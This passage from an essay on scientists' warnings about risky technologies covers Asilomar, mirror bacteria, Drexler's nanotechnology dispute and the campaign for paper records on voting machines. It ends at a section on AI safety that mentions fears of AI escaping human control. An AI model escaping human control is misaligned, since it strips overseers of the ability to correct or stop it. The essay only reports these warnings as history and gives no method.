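Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH eased the rules for experiments with *E. coli* in January 1979, after none of them had caused harm. In 1982 American regulators approved the first drug made by gene splicing, human insulin from engineered bacteria.

A clean record was weak evidence by itself, because the experiments had taken place under containment. Better evidence was that K-12 survives poorly in the gut and rarely passes on its plasmids. Anderson and another British researcher had already presented experiments on this at Asilomar, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the results.

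Relaxing the rules in response to evidence was part of the original demand. The Asilomar statement had said that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as scientists learned more about the risks.

Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks" but had been sensible to be careful without data. In 2015 he said that the committee's members had privately thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, though nobody could say the risk was zero. Fredrickson insists that a fair judgment of Asilomar must rest on what the participants could have known at the time, which excludes both the later benefits and the absence of harm. By that standard, a seven-month pause to find out more was reasonable, though a ten-year pause would have been harder to defend.

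### What the organisers left out

Critics of Asilomar complain that its organisers reduced a large question to how to keep microbes inside a laboratory. Containment does not stop someone who wants to release a microbe, and neither the 1974 letter nor the conference statement mentions weapons or the ethics of altering genes.

Biologists in the group Science for the People, from Harvard, MIT and Boston University, made a related complaint in a letter to the conference. They wrote that scientists should not decide such matters without the public, and asked for the moratorium to continue until there was a way to include the public. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticisms Fredrickson summarises, later faulted the choice of participants, the limits on discussion and the treatment of dissent. He suggested the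 organisers could have invited environmental groups, occupational health organisations and more specialists in infectious disease.

Krimsky also conceded the organisers' main defence, that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues. Participants agreed on containment in four days, but they could not have agreed on the ethics of genetic engineering in that time. Legislatures were also better placed than biologists to deal with weapons. The defence is much less convincing on infectious disease, which was central even to the narrow question of containment. When Anderson asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs capable of causing epidemics, they admitted that they had too little experience. The leading experts on splicing DNA were not the leading experts on how bacteria spread, which may be one reason they overestimated the danger.

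### The mirror bacteria warning of 2024

Fifty years after Berg's letter, another group of biologists asked their field to give up an experiment, this time considering deliberate misuse as well. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), is about bacteria that nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A *mirror bacterium* would have the opposite version of every such molecule.

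A mirror bacterium could live on nutrients that have no handedness. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The 38 authors could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had started out sceptical, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

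Their demand is stricter than Berg's. They reject containment as a solution because laboratories have accidents and because anyone who obtained a crippled mirror bacterium could remove its safeguards. They want no one to make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary, and they ask funders not to fund attempts. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, since these may make longer-lasting drugs.

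Official bodies have taken the warning seriously. In February 2026 WHO accepted, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offered few foreseeable benefits. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the warning's authors organise meetings. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no research group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. In November 2026 Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away and described policy discussions as still emerging.

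Some scientists remain unconvinced. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes one who does not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making such an organism. The scientists who issued the warning agree that it is at least a decade away, and consider that the reason to act now. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, objects more persuasively that nobody knows whether mirror bacteria could survive outside carefully controlled conditions. Those who issued the warning want to prevent anyone from releasing the bacteria to find out, but they point out that researchers can test how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules without building a whole cell.

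So far biologists have given up only something they could not yet do. The harder decision is how early to stop. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. According to WHO, some scientists would stop sooner, at the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, so a mirror version could be valuable for making drugs, but it could also be a step towards a mirror bacterium. A ban at that point would require developers to give up something they might soon be able to sell. Berg did not ask for that in his letter.

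## Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2006: the field kept the name and dropped the warning

Like the later warning about mirror bacteria, the warning about self-copying machines came before anyone could make them. In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a popular book about machines the size of molecules, a technology he called *nanotechnology*. He expected the machines to build almost anything, and he feared that they could threaten life on Earth. By 2004 American agencies were spending almost a billion dollars a year on research called nanotechnology, but none of it went to the machines Drexler had described.

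### Machines that place molecules

Drexler's book, *Engines of Creation*, observes that people have made everything from flint axes to silicon chips by chipping, melting and etching atoms in bulk, while cells handle molecules one at a time. A ribosome, for example, joins amino acids in the order given by a strand of RNA. Drexler took this as proof that molecular machines can follow a program, and expected engineers to design better ones in stages. They would first learn to make proteins that fold into useful parts. From these they would build tiny arms that could hold a reactive molecule in the right place until it bonded, and the arms would then build tougher machines. He called a machine of this kind an *assembler*.

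An assembler that can build almost anything can also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. The population would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into about 69 billion. Machines in a bottle would soon run out of materials, but some might be able to live on what plants and animals live on. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's description of artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time, crowding out real ones and covering the world in inedible foliage. People came to call this kind of accident "grey goo". Drexler also worried that someone might use the technology as a weapon.

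Drexler thought assemblers were inevitable and did not ask anyone to stop developing them. He argued that the risk of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and he wanted society to study the consequences early and prepare safeguards. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a small non-profit in California, to make this case. The institute was the main group warning about the technology and also one of its keenest promoters.

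### From assemblers to stain-resistant trousers

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but a Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, had used it in 1974 for very precise machining. Other researchers soon applied it to their own work. By 1992 Drexler was calling his idea "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish it from theirs, according to Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology history*, an account by people who shared his views.

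The US government defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across that behave in new ways because they are so small. Many chemists, materials scientists and chip designers already worked at that scale. The historian Patrick McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, points out that even a fourth-century glass cup in the British Museum owes its unusual colours to nanometre-sized particles of gold and silver. Bennett and Sarewitz report that the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, made at most a few dozen grants a year with "nano" in the title around 1990, and almost 600 in 2003.

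Mihail Roco, an engineer at the foundation, did the most to organise the funding. McCray describes him as determined to rid the subject of exaggerated claims. In 1997 federal agencies spent about $115 million on nanoscale research, with little coordination. Roco brought the agencies together, and in March 1999 he presented the White House with a plan for a *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a joint programme costing about $500 million a year. President Clinton announced it in January 2000. According to Lane and Kalil (2005), the two White House advisers who had heard Roco's plan, Clinton's budget proposed raising spending from $270 million to $495 million in a single year.

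The people promoting the programme still drew on Drexler's promises. In 1998 Neal Lane told Congress about manufactured objects that might repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. The first products were much plainer, such as sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers.

The hazard reached a large audience in April 2000, while Congress was considering the programme's budget. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote an essay in *Wired* that described self-replicating machines as a threat to humanity and called for a moratorium on research. At a Senate hearing in May, the chairman mentioned the "hysteria and fear" surrounding genetically modified food. But McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's essay influenced the debate in Congress that summer. Semiconductor companies lobbied for the programme, and both parties supported it.

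### One phrase in the 2003 Act

Three years later Congress came close to giving Drexler what he wanted. The House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* would have had the National Academy of Sciences study whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. The reviewers were to identify the main obstacles and seek a consensus. If they thought it feasible, they were to estimate when it might reach commercial scale and propose a research agenda. The House passed the bill in May by 405 to 19.

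The version that became law on 3 December, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules drift in a liquid and stick together where their shapes match, with no mechanical arm to place them. Drexler's own book described biologists mixing the proteins of a virus in a test tube and getting working viruses. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued in 2004 that the change had made the study useless because self-assembly plainly worked. That argument was slightly overstated, because the Act called for a study of self-assembly for manufacturing devices, which is harder than reassembling a virus. But the reviewers no longer had to consider Drexler's proposal. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology complained in Nanotechnology Now that the new phrase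 was similar enough to the old one to fool people.

The NanoBusiness Alliance was a trade group for companies working on mainstream nanotechnology. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. According to The New Atlantis, however, another Alliance official had already admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to take it out. The admission is more credible because it embarrassed the Alliance, but it does not prove that the request caused the removal.

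Congress still addressed the hazard in another clause, which ordered a study of whether the country needed guidelines for self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into the environment. Legislators did not ask whether anyone could build such machines.

### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Two days before the president signed the Act, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and had testified to Congress in favour of the initiative. Baum (2003) explains in the introduction, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, that both men thought nanotechnology had almost unlimited potential, but that Smalley did not believe assemblers were physically possible.

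Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms together. Smalley answered that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, but he conceded that something like an enzyme could do the work. Drexler had the better of this argument, since enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without a separate grip on every atom.

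Smalley then argued that an assembler that used enzymes would be limited because enzymes work in water. It could never build anything that water destroys, he wrote, and no living thing makes steel or silicon crystals. (He overstated the limit, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents.) Without water, Smalley argued, Drexler needed a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler responded that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring molecules together in a dry environment, and neighbouring groups of atoms would do the work that a solvent does in ordinary chemistry. This was consistent with his earlier technical writing, but it meant he could no longer rely on his best evidence, the ribosome, which is a molecular machine that builds things in water. He could offer only calculations for the dry version.

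Smalley made his best argument, which was about control, in his last letter. He wrote that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way you want. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and an arm that can push in only a few directions cannot guide them all. Drexler had suggested choosing other molecules or conditions whenever a reaction went wrong, but Smalley expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

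The number of steps makes reliability crucial. If a part takes 10,000 reactions to build and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only about one part in 22,000 will be perfect. If each reaction fails only once in a million attempts, about 99% of parts will be perfect. Drexler claimed that suitable reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer, and cited the analysis in his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument for this, and neither of them had an experiment that could settle the question.

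Both Smalley and Drexler raised the public's reaction to nanotechnology, which has no bearing on whether an assembler would work. Smalley ended by describing essays he had read by schoolchildren near Houston. Nearly half the children assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of those were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler had warned that false assurances of impossibility would fail and expose researchers to a public backlash.

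The exchange settled Smalley's objection about fingers but not whether an assembler could be built. Each man placed the burden of proof on the other. Smalley treated Drexler's lack of a working strategy as evidence that the idea could not work, while Drexler treated the lack of a successful refutation as support for it. Drexler had not shown that anyone could build an assembler, but Smalley was claiming that nobody ever could, which is much harder to establish.

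The physicist Richard Jones makes a more useful criticism in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Soft Machines). He argues that physics works so differently at the scale of molecules in water that biological machines run on different principles from factory machines. Ribosomes are therefore weaker evidence for tiny gears and conveyors than Drexler thought. Jones adds that researchers have used the tip of a special microscope to make individual molecules react. This supports the basic idea, but the method proved harder and less useful than people had expected.

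### Money or disbelief?

Mainstream researchers had reason to distance themselves from talk of the hazard, because their grants depended on public goodwill and protests had recently damaged the market for genetically modified crops. According to Baum, Smalley believed that discussing nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it. Drexler quoted Smalley dismissing a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" and urging, in the same passage, that the initiative go ahead.

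The other explanation is that they thought assemblers were impossible, and the timing supports it. Whole Earth Review's *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) called Drexler's followers a "cult", and by 1991 *Science* was reporting fellow scientists' scorn for him. The large federal budgets came nearly a decade later, so they cannot have created the disbelief. Smalley, later a critic, told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. Money was still a concern for some early critics, who complained that Drexler's ideas might draw funds away from laboratory research.

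Some of the programme's advocates repeated Drexler's more ambitious promises but left out the dangers he described. The wish for funding explains this choice better than doubts about the chemistry, because anyone who thought assemblers were impossible should have stopped talking about self-repairing objects as well as runaway machines. Smalley, another advocate, was fairly consistent, because he mostly promised things that he thought chemists could make.

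Drexler's supporters go further and say that chemists hijacked money meant for molecular manufacturing. Jones considers this account misleading at almost every point. He also estimates that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was done in the United States, and says that the quarrel hardly mattered elsewhere. McCray's history partly supports Jones, because Roco designed the programme from the start for the broader kind of research. But some members of Congress probably thought they were paying for something closer to Drexler's vision. In the House debate of November 2003, one congressman spoke of moving into "an age of self-replication".

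### A new danger under the same name

As the definition widened, safety concerns multiplied. A material can behave differently in very small pieces, partly because they have far more surface for their weight. Cutting a cube one micrometre wide into cubes ten nanometres wide increases the total surface area a hundredfold. Manufacturers want these particles because they are more reactive, but that reactivity also means tests on larger grains may not show whether the particles are safe to inhale.

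In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report that the government had commissioned. They concluded that most nanotechnologies posed no new risks, but that loose manufactured nanoparticles might. They recommended that regulators treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new chemical, and that factories and laboratories avoid releasing such particles until scientists knew more about them.

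Developers could respond to this warning much more easily than to Drexler's. The particles existed, toxicologists could test them on cells and animals, and chemical regulators already had the power to act. Environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth also took up the subject. An essay in The Conversation credits the field with handling these risks well, by involving outsiders early and agreeing on standards. Andrew Maynard, who co-wrote it, helped to lead that work for the US government, so he was partly judging his own record.

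The 2003 Act included safety in the programme, but its list of funding reserved no money specifically for safety research. It authorised about $3.68 billion over four years for five agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency, the only one of the five whose main task is to protect health and the environment, could receive about $25 million of this, or 0.7%. The true share for safety research could have been larger, because the Act let the other agencies fund it too.

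### Drexler revises the scenario

On 9 June 2004 Drexler withdrew much of the warning that had made him famous, in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he and Phoenix published in the journal *Nanotechnology*. The paper argued that nobody needs to build anything like a runaway replicator, because molecular manufacturing would be easier and work better without one. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as an answer to an "overactive fear of grey goo".

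Drexler's design had changed since 1986. The early assemblers were small, independent machines that could copy themselves. The later ones were fixed parts of a desktop factory and depended on supplied materials. Such a factory could make another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but its parts could not escape and feed on plants. Somebody would have to design a dangerous replicator on purpose. Drexler and Phoenix wanted a ban on building one, but thought new weapons were a greater concern.

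According to *Notes & Briefs* in The New Atlantis, Drexler had been saying for a decade that a grey goo accident was extremely unlikely. The public had mostly heard the older version of his warning, from Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002). Fame had therefore done the warning group little good, because it fixed attention on the part of the warning that Drexler trusted least and gave Smalley a frightening scenario to dismiss.

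### Dilution, correction, or both?

The field's loss of concern about the accident is better described as a correction of the warning than a dilution of it. Experts had challenged the scenario, and the man who proposed it had concluded that a sensible design would avoid the problem. The description holds even if many in the field had stopped worrying earlier for worse reasons.

Nobody had answered Drexler's request for an independent review when Congress replaced "molecular manufacturing" with "molecular self-assembly". The substitution worked because "nanotechnology" by then covered both. The wider term let officials say truthfully that they were studying the risks of nanotechnology while nobody studied the risk that Drexler had raised. A wider term does not have to displace the older concern, as the arguments over "AI safety" also show, and toxic particles deserved attention whatever happened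 with assemblers. At the end of 2003, the US programme was at the second of the five steps, "studied", on guidelines for self-replicating machines, and at the first on whether such machines could exist.

A review would have cost very little compared with $3.68 billion. If Smalley was right, it could have reassured the children in Houston with more authority than he could alone. The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, eventually examined Drexler's proposal anyway. It concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately the proposed systems would work, and called for exploratory experiments. Several years later, The New Atlantis reported that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to such experiments.

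## Electronic voting machines, 2000 to 2026: computer scientists persuaded the buyers

The computer scientists who criticised electronic voting machines in the early 2000s could examine a product already on sale, whereas nobody could build the machine Drexler had warned about and nobody was waiting to buy one. The buyers of voting machines were public officials, and the scientists asked them to refuse any machine that kept no paper record of the votes. By 2026, Louisiana was the only state that still relied on machines without a paper record.

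### What a paper record adds

A *direct recording electronic* machine, or DRE, shows the ballot on a touch screen and stores the votes in its memory. Voters can check a summary on the screen, but they cannot see what the machine writes to memory. Verified Voting's *Resolution on Electronic Voting*, a 2003 petition, describes how a programmer could exploit this by writing software that records a few votes for party A as votes for party B, but only on election day, so that earlier tests would find nothing wrong. A recount would not reveal the change, because it would read the same altered memory.

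Banks also depend on computers, but they record who made each payment, so they can trace an error. David Dill, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote the petition, told Stanford Magazine that voting machines cannot keep such records because votes are anonymous.

The problem arose in a real election in November 2006, when paperless machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice from about 18,000 voters in a race for Congress. The winner's margin was fewer than 400 votes. The voters might have skipped the race, perhaps because of a confusing screen, or the machines might have lost their votes. Officials had no paper ballots that could settle the question.

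With a *voter-verified paper record*, either the machine prints each vote or the voter marks a paper ballot that a scanner reads. The voter checks the paper before it goes into a ballot box, and the paper takes precedence over the electronic count if the two differ. The software may still be faulty, but officials can find the fault and correct the result.

They do not have to count every ballot to do so. Suppose that 100,000 people vote, and the scanners report 52,000 votes for Ames and 48,000 for Burke. Each Burke ballot that a scanner misreads as an Ames ballot changes the margin by two, so if Ames did not win, the scanners must have misread at least 2,000 ballots, or 2%. Auditors draw 200 ballots at random and compare each one with the scanner's record of it. If the scanners had misread 2% of the ballots, the chance that all 200 would match would be 0.98 to the 200th power, or about 1.8%.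 A perfect match is therefore strong evidence that Ames won. If the auditors find errors, they draw more ballots, and if necessary they count them all. An audit is *risk-limiting* if it continues until the chance of confirming a wrong winner is below a fixed limit.

Close races need larger samples. If Ames led by only 200 votes, 100 wrong ballots could erase the lead, and a sample of 200 would miss all of them about 82% of the time. The auditors would need to check about 3,000 ballots to reduce that chance to 5%.

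### Officials with money to spend

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, in which Florida officials struggled to interpret badly punched cards, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002. It phased out punch cards and lever machines and required every polling place to have voting equipment accessible to disabled people by 2006. The government planned to spend $3 billion to upgrade voting technology, according to The New York Sun's *Record Number of U.S. Voters To Use Paper Ballots*. Touch screens seemed to solve both problems, since they left no half-punched holes and could read the ballot aloud to blind voters through headphones.

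Rebecca Mercuri, a computer scientist whose doctoral thesis was on electronic vote counting, was already arguing against paperless machines. She proposed that the machine print each vote behind glass, so that the voter could check the paper but not take it away and sell the vote. Few specialists worked on the subject, and they faced manufacturers with large contracts and officials with a deadline.

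Dill joined the dispute in January 2003, when Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, was preparing to spend $20 million on touch screens made by Sequoia Voting Systems. He testified against the purchase and then circulated his petition. Government Technology's *Computerized Voting Systems Pose Unacceptable Risks* reported 88 signatures from computer scientists and technologists. The petition later reached about 5,500 signatures, but some came from ordinary citizens, so the total does not measure expert opinion.

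The petition asked officials not to buy or use machines without a record that voters could check, and to replace or modify those already in use. It called for making the record a condition of certification, the official approval that most states require before a county can use a machine. It also called for manual recounts often enough that errors were likely to be found. Officials could meet these demands with equipment already on sale, either optical scanners for paper ballots or touch screens with printers. Alice Hamilton, by contrast, had needed the makers of leaded petrol to admit that a substitute existed.

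Dill also placed the burden of proof on the people who ran elections. "It is not enough for elections to be accurate", he wrote in the slides for *The Battle for Accountable Voting Systems*, because the public has to know that they are. By that standard, he only had to show that nobody could rule out a stolen election, not that one had happened.

### Reading Diebold's code

Manufacturers kept their software secret, so critics could say little about particular flaws until source code for a Diebold machine appeared on the internet. Diebold was the second-largest manufacturer, with systems in 37 states. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues examined nearly 50,000 lines of this code in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004), and first published their findings in July 2003.

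Voters activated the Diebold machine with a smartcard, which the machine cancelled after they voted. But it could not reliably tell a genuine card from a forgery, so voters could program their own cards at home and vote as often as they liked without leaving a trace. A forged card could also close the polls early. The machines did not prove their identity when they sent in results, so someone who intercepted the connection could change the totals. A poll worker could work out how individuals had voted. Kohno and colleagues concluded that the system was unsuitable for a general election.

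The computer scientists had studied software from April 2002, but not the separate program that added up the results from all the machines. Diebold's spokesman replied that the machines in use ran updated code, according to a note in MIT Technology Review's *Valid Voting?*. The objection was fair, but outsiders could not check it because the newer code was secret.

The company's customers had the system examined. Maryland hired two firms and Ohio hired a third. Kohno and colleagues report that all three reviews supported their findings, and that many of the flaws remained in recent versions, including the machines Maryland had just bought. In a mock election, one firm's testers used altered smartcards to vote more than once. Maryland overrode the warnings and kept using the machines for more than a decade.

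In September 2006 three Princeton researchers went further by attacking a real Diebold machine, which they had obtained from a private party (Feldman, Halderman and Felten, 2006). They showed that someone with access to it for one minute could install software that stole votes and altered every record and counter to match. The software could also spread silently from one machine to another.

A public demonstration like this can reach people whom a technical paper cannot, because an election official who has never read source code can understand that a machine reported the wrong winner. The demonstration also weakened the argument that years of apparently trouble-free elections had shown the machines to be safe, since a successful attack might leave no evidence. It did not show that anyone had stolen a real election, or how easily an attacker could get past poll workers and locked doors.

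### California withdraws its approval

California counties bought their own voting machines but could use only those the state had certified. By 2006 some of the academic critics were advising the state. In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) examined part of Diebold's software for a state advisory board because the official testing laboratories had not reviewed it thoroughly.

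In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, commissioned a much broader review from the University of California, led by two of the three, Matt Bishop and David Wagner. electionline (2007) put the expected cost at $1.8 million, of which $760,000 came from the Help America Vote Act and most of the rest from the manufacturers. The state controlled the study, whereas Ethyl had a veto over what researchers published when it paid for research into its own product.

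Three teams, each of about seven people, studied the documents and source code, and a "red team" tried to break into each system as an attacker would. The red teams defeated the security of all three systems. IT World Canada reported a Sequoia spokeswoman's objection that the tests had not used the procedures of an actual election. Bishop (2007), in *Overview of Red Team Reports*, acknowledges that the testers deliberately made no allowance for protective measures by vendors or counties. The results therefore show what an attacker could do to an unguarded machine, not how likely an attack was to succeed in a polling place. Matt Blaze, one of the source-code reviewers, replied that the machines' own security mechanisms "simply don't work properly" (quoted in Schneier, *More on the California Voting Machine Review*). If he was right, counties would have had to rely almost entirely on locks,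 seals and careful staff.

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from the systems and allowed their use again only under new conditions on security and auditing. Election Systems & Software (ES&S), which supplied Los Angeles County, had submitted its system late for testing. That system also lost its approval that day. According to the California Secretary of State, it regained approval, with conditions, in January 2008, after the testers had examined it.

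California could be strict more easily because many of its voters already used paper, at least two thirds of them in November 2006 according to an estimate quoted in Government Technology. Withdrawing approval would have been far more disruptive in a state where everybody voted on touch screens. Ohio completed a similar review in December 2007, and its testers also recommended decertification (Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, 2008).

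### Why the manufacturers did not need convincing

Once a state required paper records, manufacturers had to supply them or lose the state's business, whether or not they agreed that their machines were unsafe. Biologists who ignored the gene-splicing rules could similarly lose their grants. Unlike a single battery firm that slowed its chargers, a manufacturer that added paper records would not be at a competitive disadvantage, because rivals without them could not sell in that state.

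Complying did not cost the manufacturers very much. *Optical Scanners Winning War of Voting Machines* (Mark, 2008) reports their claim that they had offered touch screens with paper trails in 2004, but that their customers had insisted on paperless ones. The manufacturers had an obvious reason to blame their customers. Still, they could profit from the change, since states that gave up touch screens had to replace them, and Diebold and others also made scanners for paper ballots. States often bought the replacements from the same companies.

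Only eight states required paper backups in 2004, but 32 had paper ballots or printers statewide by 2008, according to Computerwoche's *E-voting report*. Mark found that every county that had changed its system since 2006 chose optical scanners. Thousands of touch screens, some only a few years old, sat unused in warehouses from California to Florida.

The computer scientists deserve only part of the credit. *Many states turning to paper ballots for fall* (Mooney, 2008) attributes the return to paper to a series of malfunctions in 2004 and 2006, and Florida passed its law after the trouble in Sarasota. But malfunctions alone might have led officials to buy newer touch screens. The scientists had proposed a specific remedy years earlier, and Bowen's office cited their reviews as grounds for California's decision at the time, which is good evidence that the reviews had influence there.

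Congress never required paper nationwide. A bill by Representative Rush Holt failed despite support from both parties. Some election officials opposed it. Some campaigners for secure elections also opposed it, because it would have allowed electronic machines to remain in use.

### The blind voter's objection

Officials worried about the cost of printers and about paper jams on election day. Disability advocates had the more fundamental objection that blind voters who need someone else to read and mark a paper ballot have to reveal their vote, while an electronic machine with headphones lets them vote in secret. Jim Dickson of the American Association of People with Disabilities, who was blind, called the case for a paper trail "a bogus argument" that had delayed electronic voting in many states, according to VotersUnite. He was speaking at a briefing sponsored by an industry trade group,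 but the problem was still real. Kohno and colleagues had themselves written that electronic voting could greatly improve access if its makers got the security right.

At a 2007 hearing on California's review, most of the disabled speakers and their advocates also warned against going back to paper, according to *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen’s ‘Top-To-Bottom Review’ of Voting Systems*, published by the activist site The Brad Blog. But the reviewers had found that none of the tested machines met the federal accessibility standards, so paperless voting was not delivering everything its defenders claimed.

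The *ballot-marking device* answered much of the objection. Like a DRE, it has a touch screen and audio, but it prints a paper ballot instead of storing the votes, and a separate scanner counts the ballot. Disabled voters can mark a ballot privately, and auditors can check it afterwards. A blind voter still has to trust a machine to read the printed ballot back, and sighted voters may not bother to read theirs. Some devices also print the votes for the scanner as a barcode, which no voter can check by eye. If the device prints the wrong name and nobody notices, an audit of the paper ballots will not detect the error.

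### Russian interference and a second round of money

Progress slowed after 2008. The federal Election Assistance Commission's *The 2008 Election Administration and Voting Survey* counted 218,370 paperless touch screens in 21 states and the District of Columbia. The states had already spent much of their federal money on these machines, which could last for many years.

Then Russia targeted election systems in all 50 states during the 2016 campaign. Verified Voting's *Preparing for 2024* (2023) calls that election a watershed for public and official awareness of the need for paper. Investigators found no evidence that anybody had changed votes, and the machines' weaknesses were much the same as before, but officials could no longer treat a capable attacker as hypothetical. Virginia decertified its remaining paperless machines. Congress, whose grants had helped states buy paperless machines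 after 2002, gave the states $380 million for election security in 2018 and another $425 million in 2020, which helped them buy replacements. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, credits this new money with much of the progress since 2016.

No single data series covers the whole period. According to figures Mark cites, electronic machines, with or without paper, served 37.6% of voters in 2006 and 32.6% in 2008. Two better measures are available from 2016. The Reuters journalist Zdun and Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’* use Verified Voting's data on where registered voters live, while the Brennan Center estimates the share of votes on paper.

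| Election | Registered voters in places with paperless machines | Votes with a paper record |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22% | 82% |
| 2020 | under 9% | 93% |
| 2022 | about 5% | no estimate |
| 2024 | 1.3% | about 98% (forecast) |

The two measures differ partly because people who live in places with paperless machines can often vote by post, on paper.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) projected that 96% of voters would have a paper trail in 2026. The apparent decline is probably misleading, because the remaining 4% appears to include voters using touch screens that print a record. Sherman (2026) reports that by January 2026 only Louisiana still used machines without a paper trail. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), about 1.9 million people voted in person there in 2024. That was about 1.2% of the national vote, so the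 true share of voters with a paper trail in 2026 was probably close to 99%.

Georgia showed the benefit of paper ballots in 2020. It had used paperless machines from 2002 to 2019 and replaced them just before a close presidential election. When Donald Trump claimed fraud, officials counted every ballot by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won, which they could not have done with the old machines.

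### What states have still not adopted

Louisiana accepted the argument for paper in 2021, when it passed a law requiring new voting systems to produce a record voters can check. But buyers have leverage only if they complete a purchase, and five years later the state still had not replaced its old machines. Two earlier attempts had failed, and some of the machines were about 35 years old, according to WBRZ's *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines* (2026). The state certified six paper-based systems in 2026 and invited their makers to negotiate in October.

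Computer scientists wanted paper so that machines could do the counting and officials could check a sample. Trump and his allies, who have falsely claimed that machines switched votes in 2020, also call for paper, but they want people to count all ballots by hand. In October 2026 a Republican group in Texas sued to require this, as Votebeat's *A Republican group in Texas has sued to require that all ballots* (2026) reports, although the state already hand-counted a portion of its paper ballots.

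States have been slower to adopt good audits than paper. About five years after the 2002 Act, the Pew Charitable Trusts found that 16 states required manual audits. The Bipartisan Policy Center now counts 49 states that conduct some kind of audit, but says only that these "may involve" recounting a sample by hand. After the 2016 election, Colorado became the first state to introduce risk-limiting audits statewide, while other states have used weaker checks, such as auditing a fixed percentage of ballots. On the five-step scale, most states had therefore adopted paper in practice by 2024 but audits only in weakened form. In the example of Ames and Burke, a fixed 1% audit would check 1,000 ballots. If 2,000 ballots were wrong, the audit would almost certainly find at least one of them. But if the candidates were only 200 votes apart and 100 ballots were wrong, it would miss all 100 about 37%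 of the time.

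## AI safety, 2000 to 2025: from outside critics to company founders

People who warned around 2000 that artificial intelligence might escape human control could not take their case to state certification officials, as critics of voting machines could, because nobody was selling the AI they feared. Over the next twenty years, some of them advised, funded or founded the companies that set out to build it.

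### A small institute and an influential book

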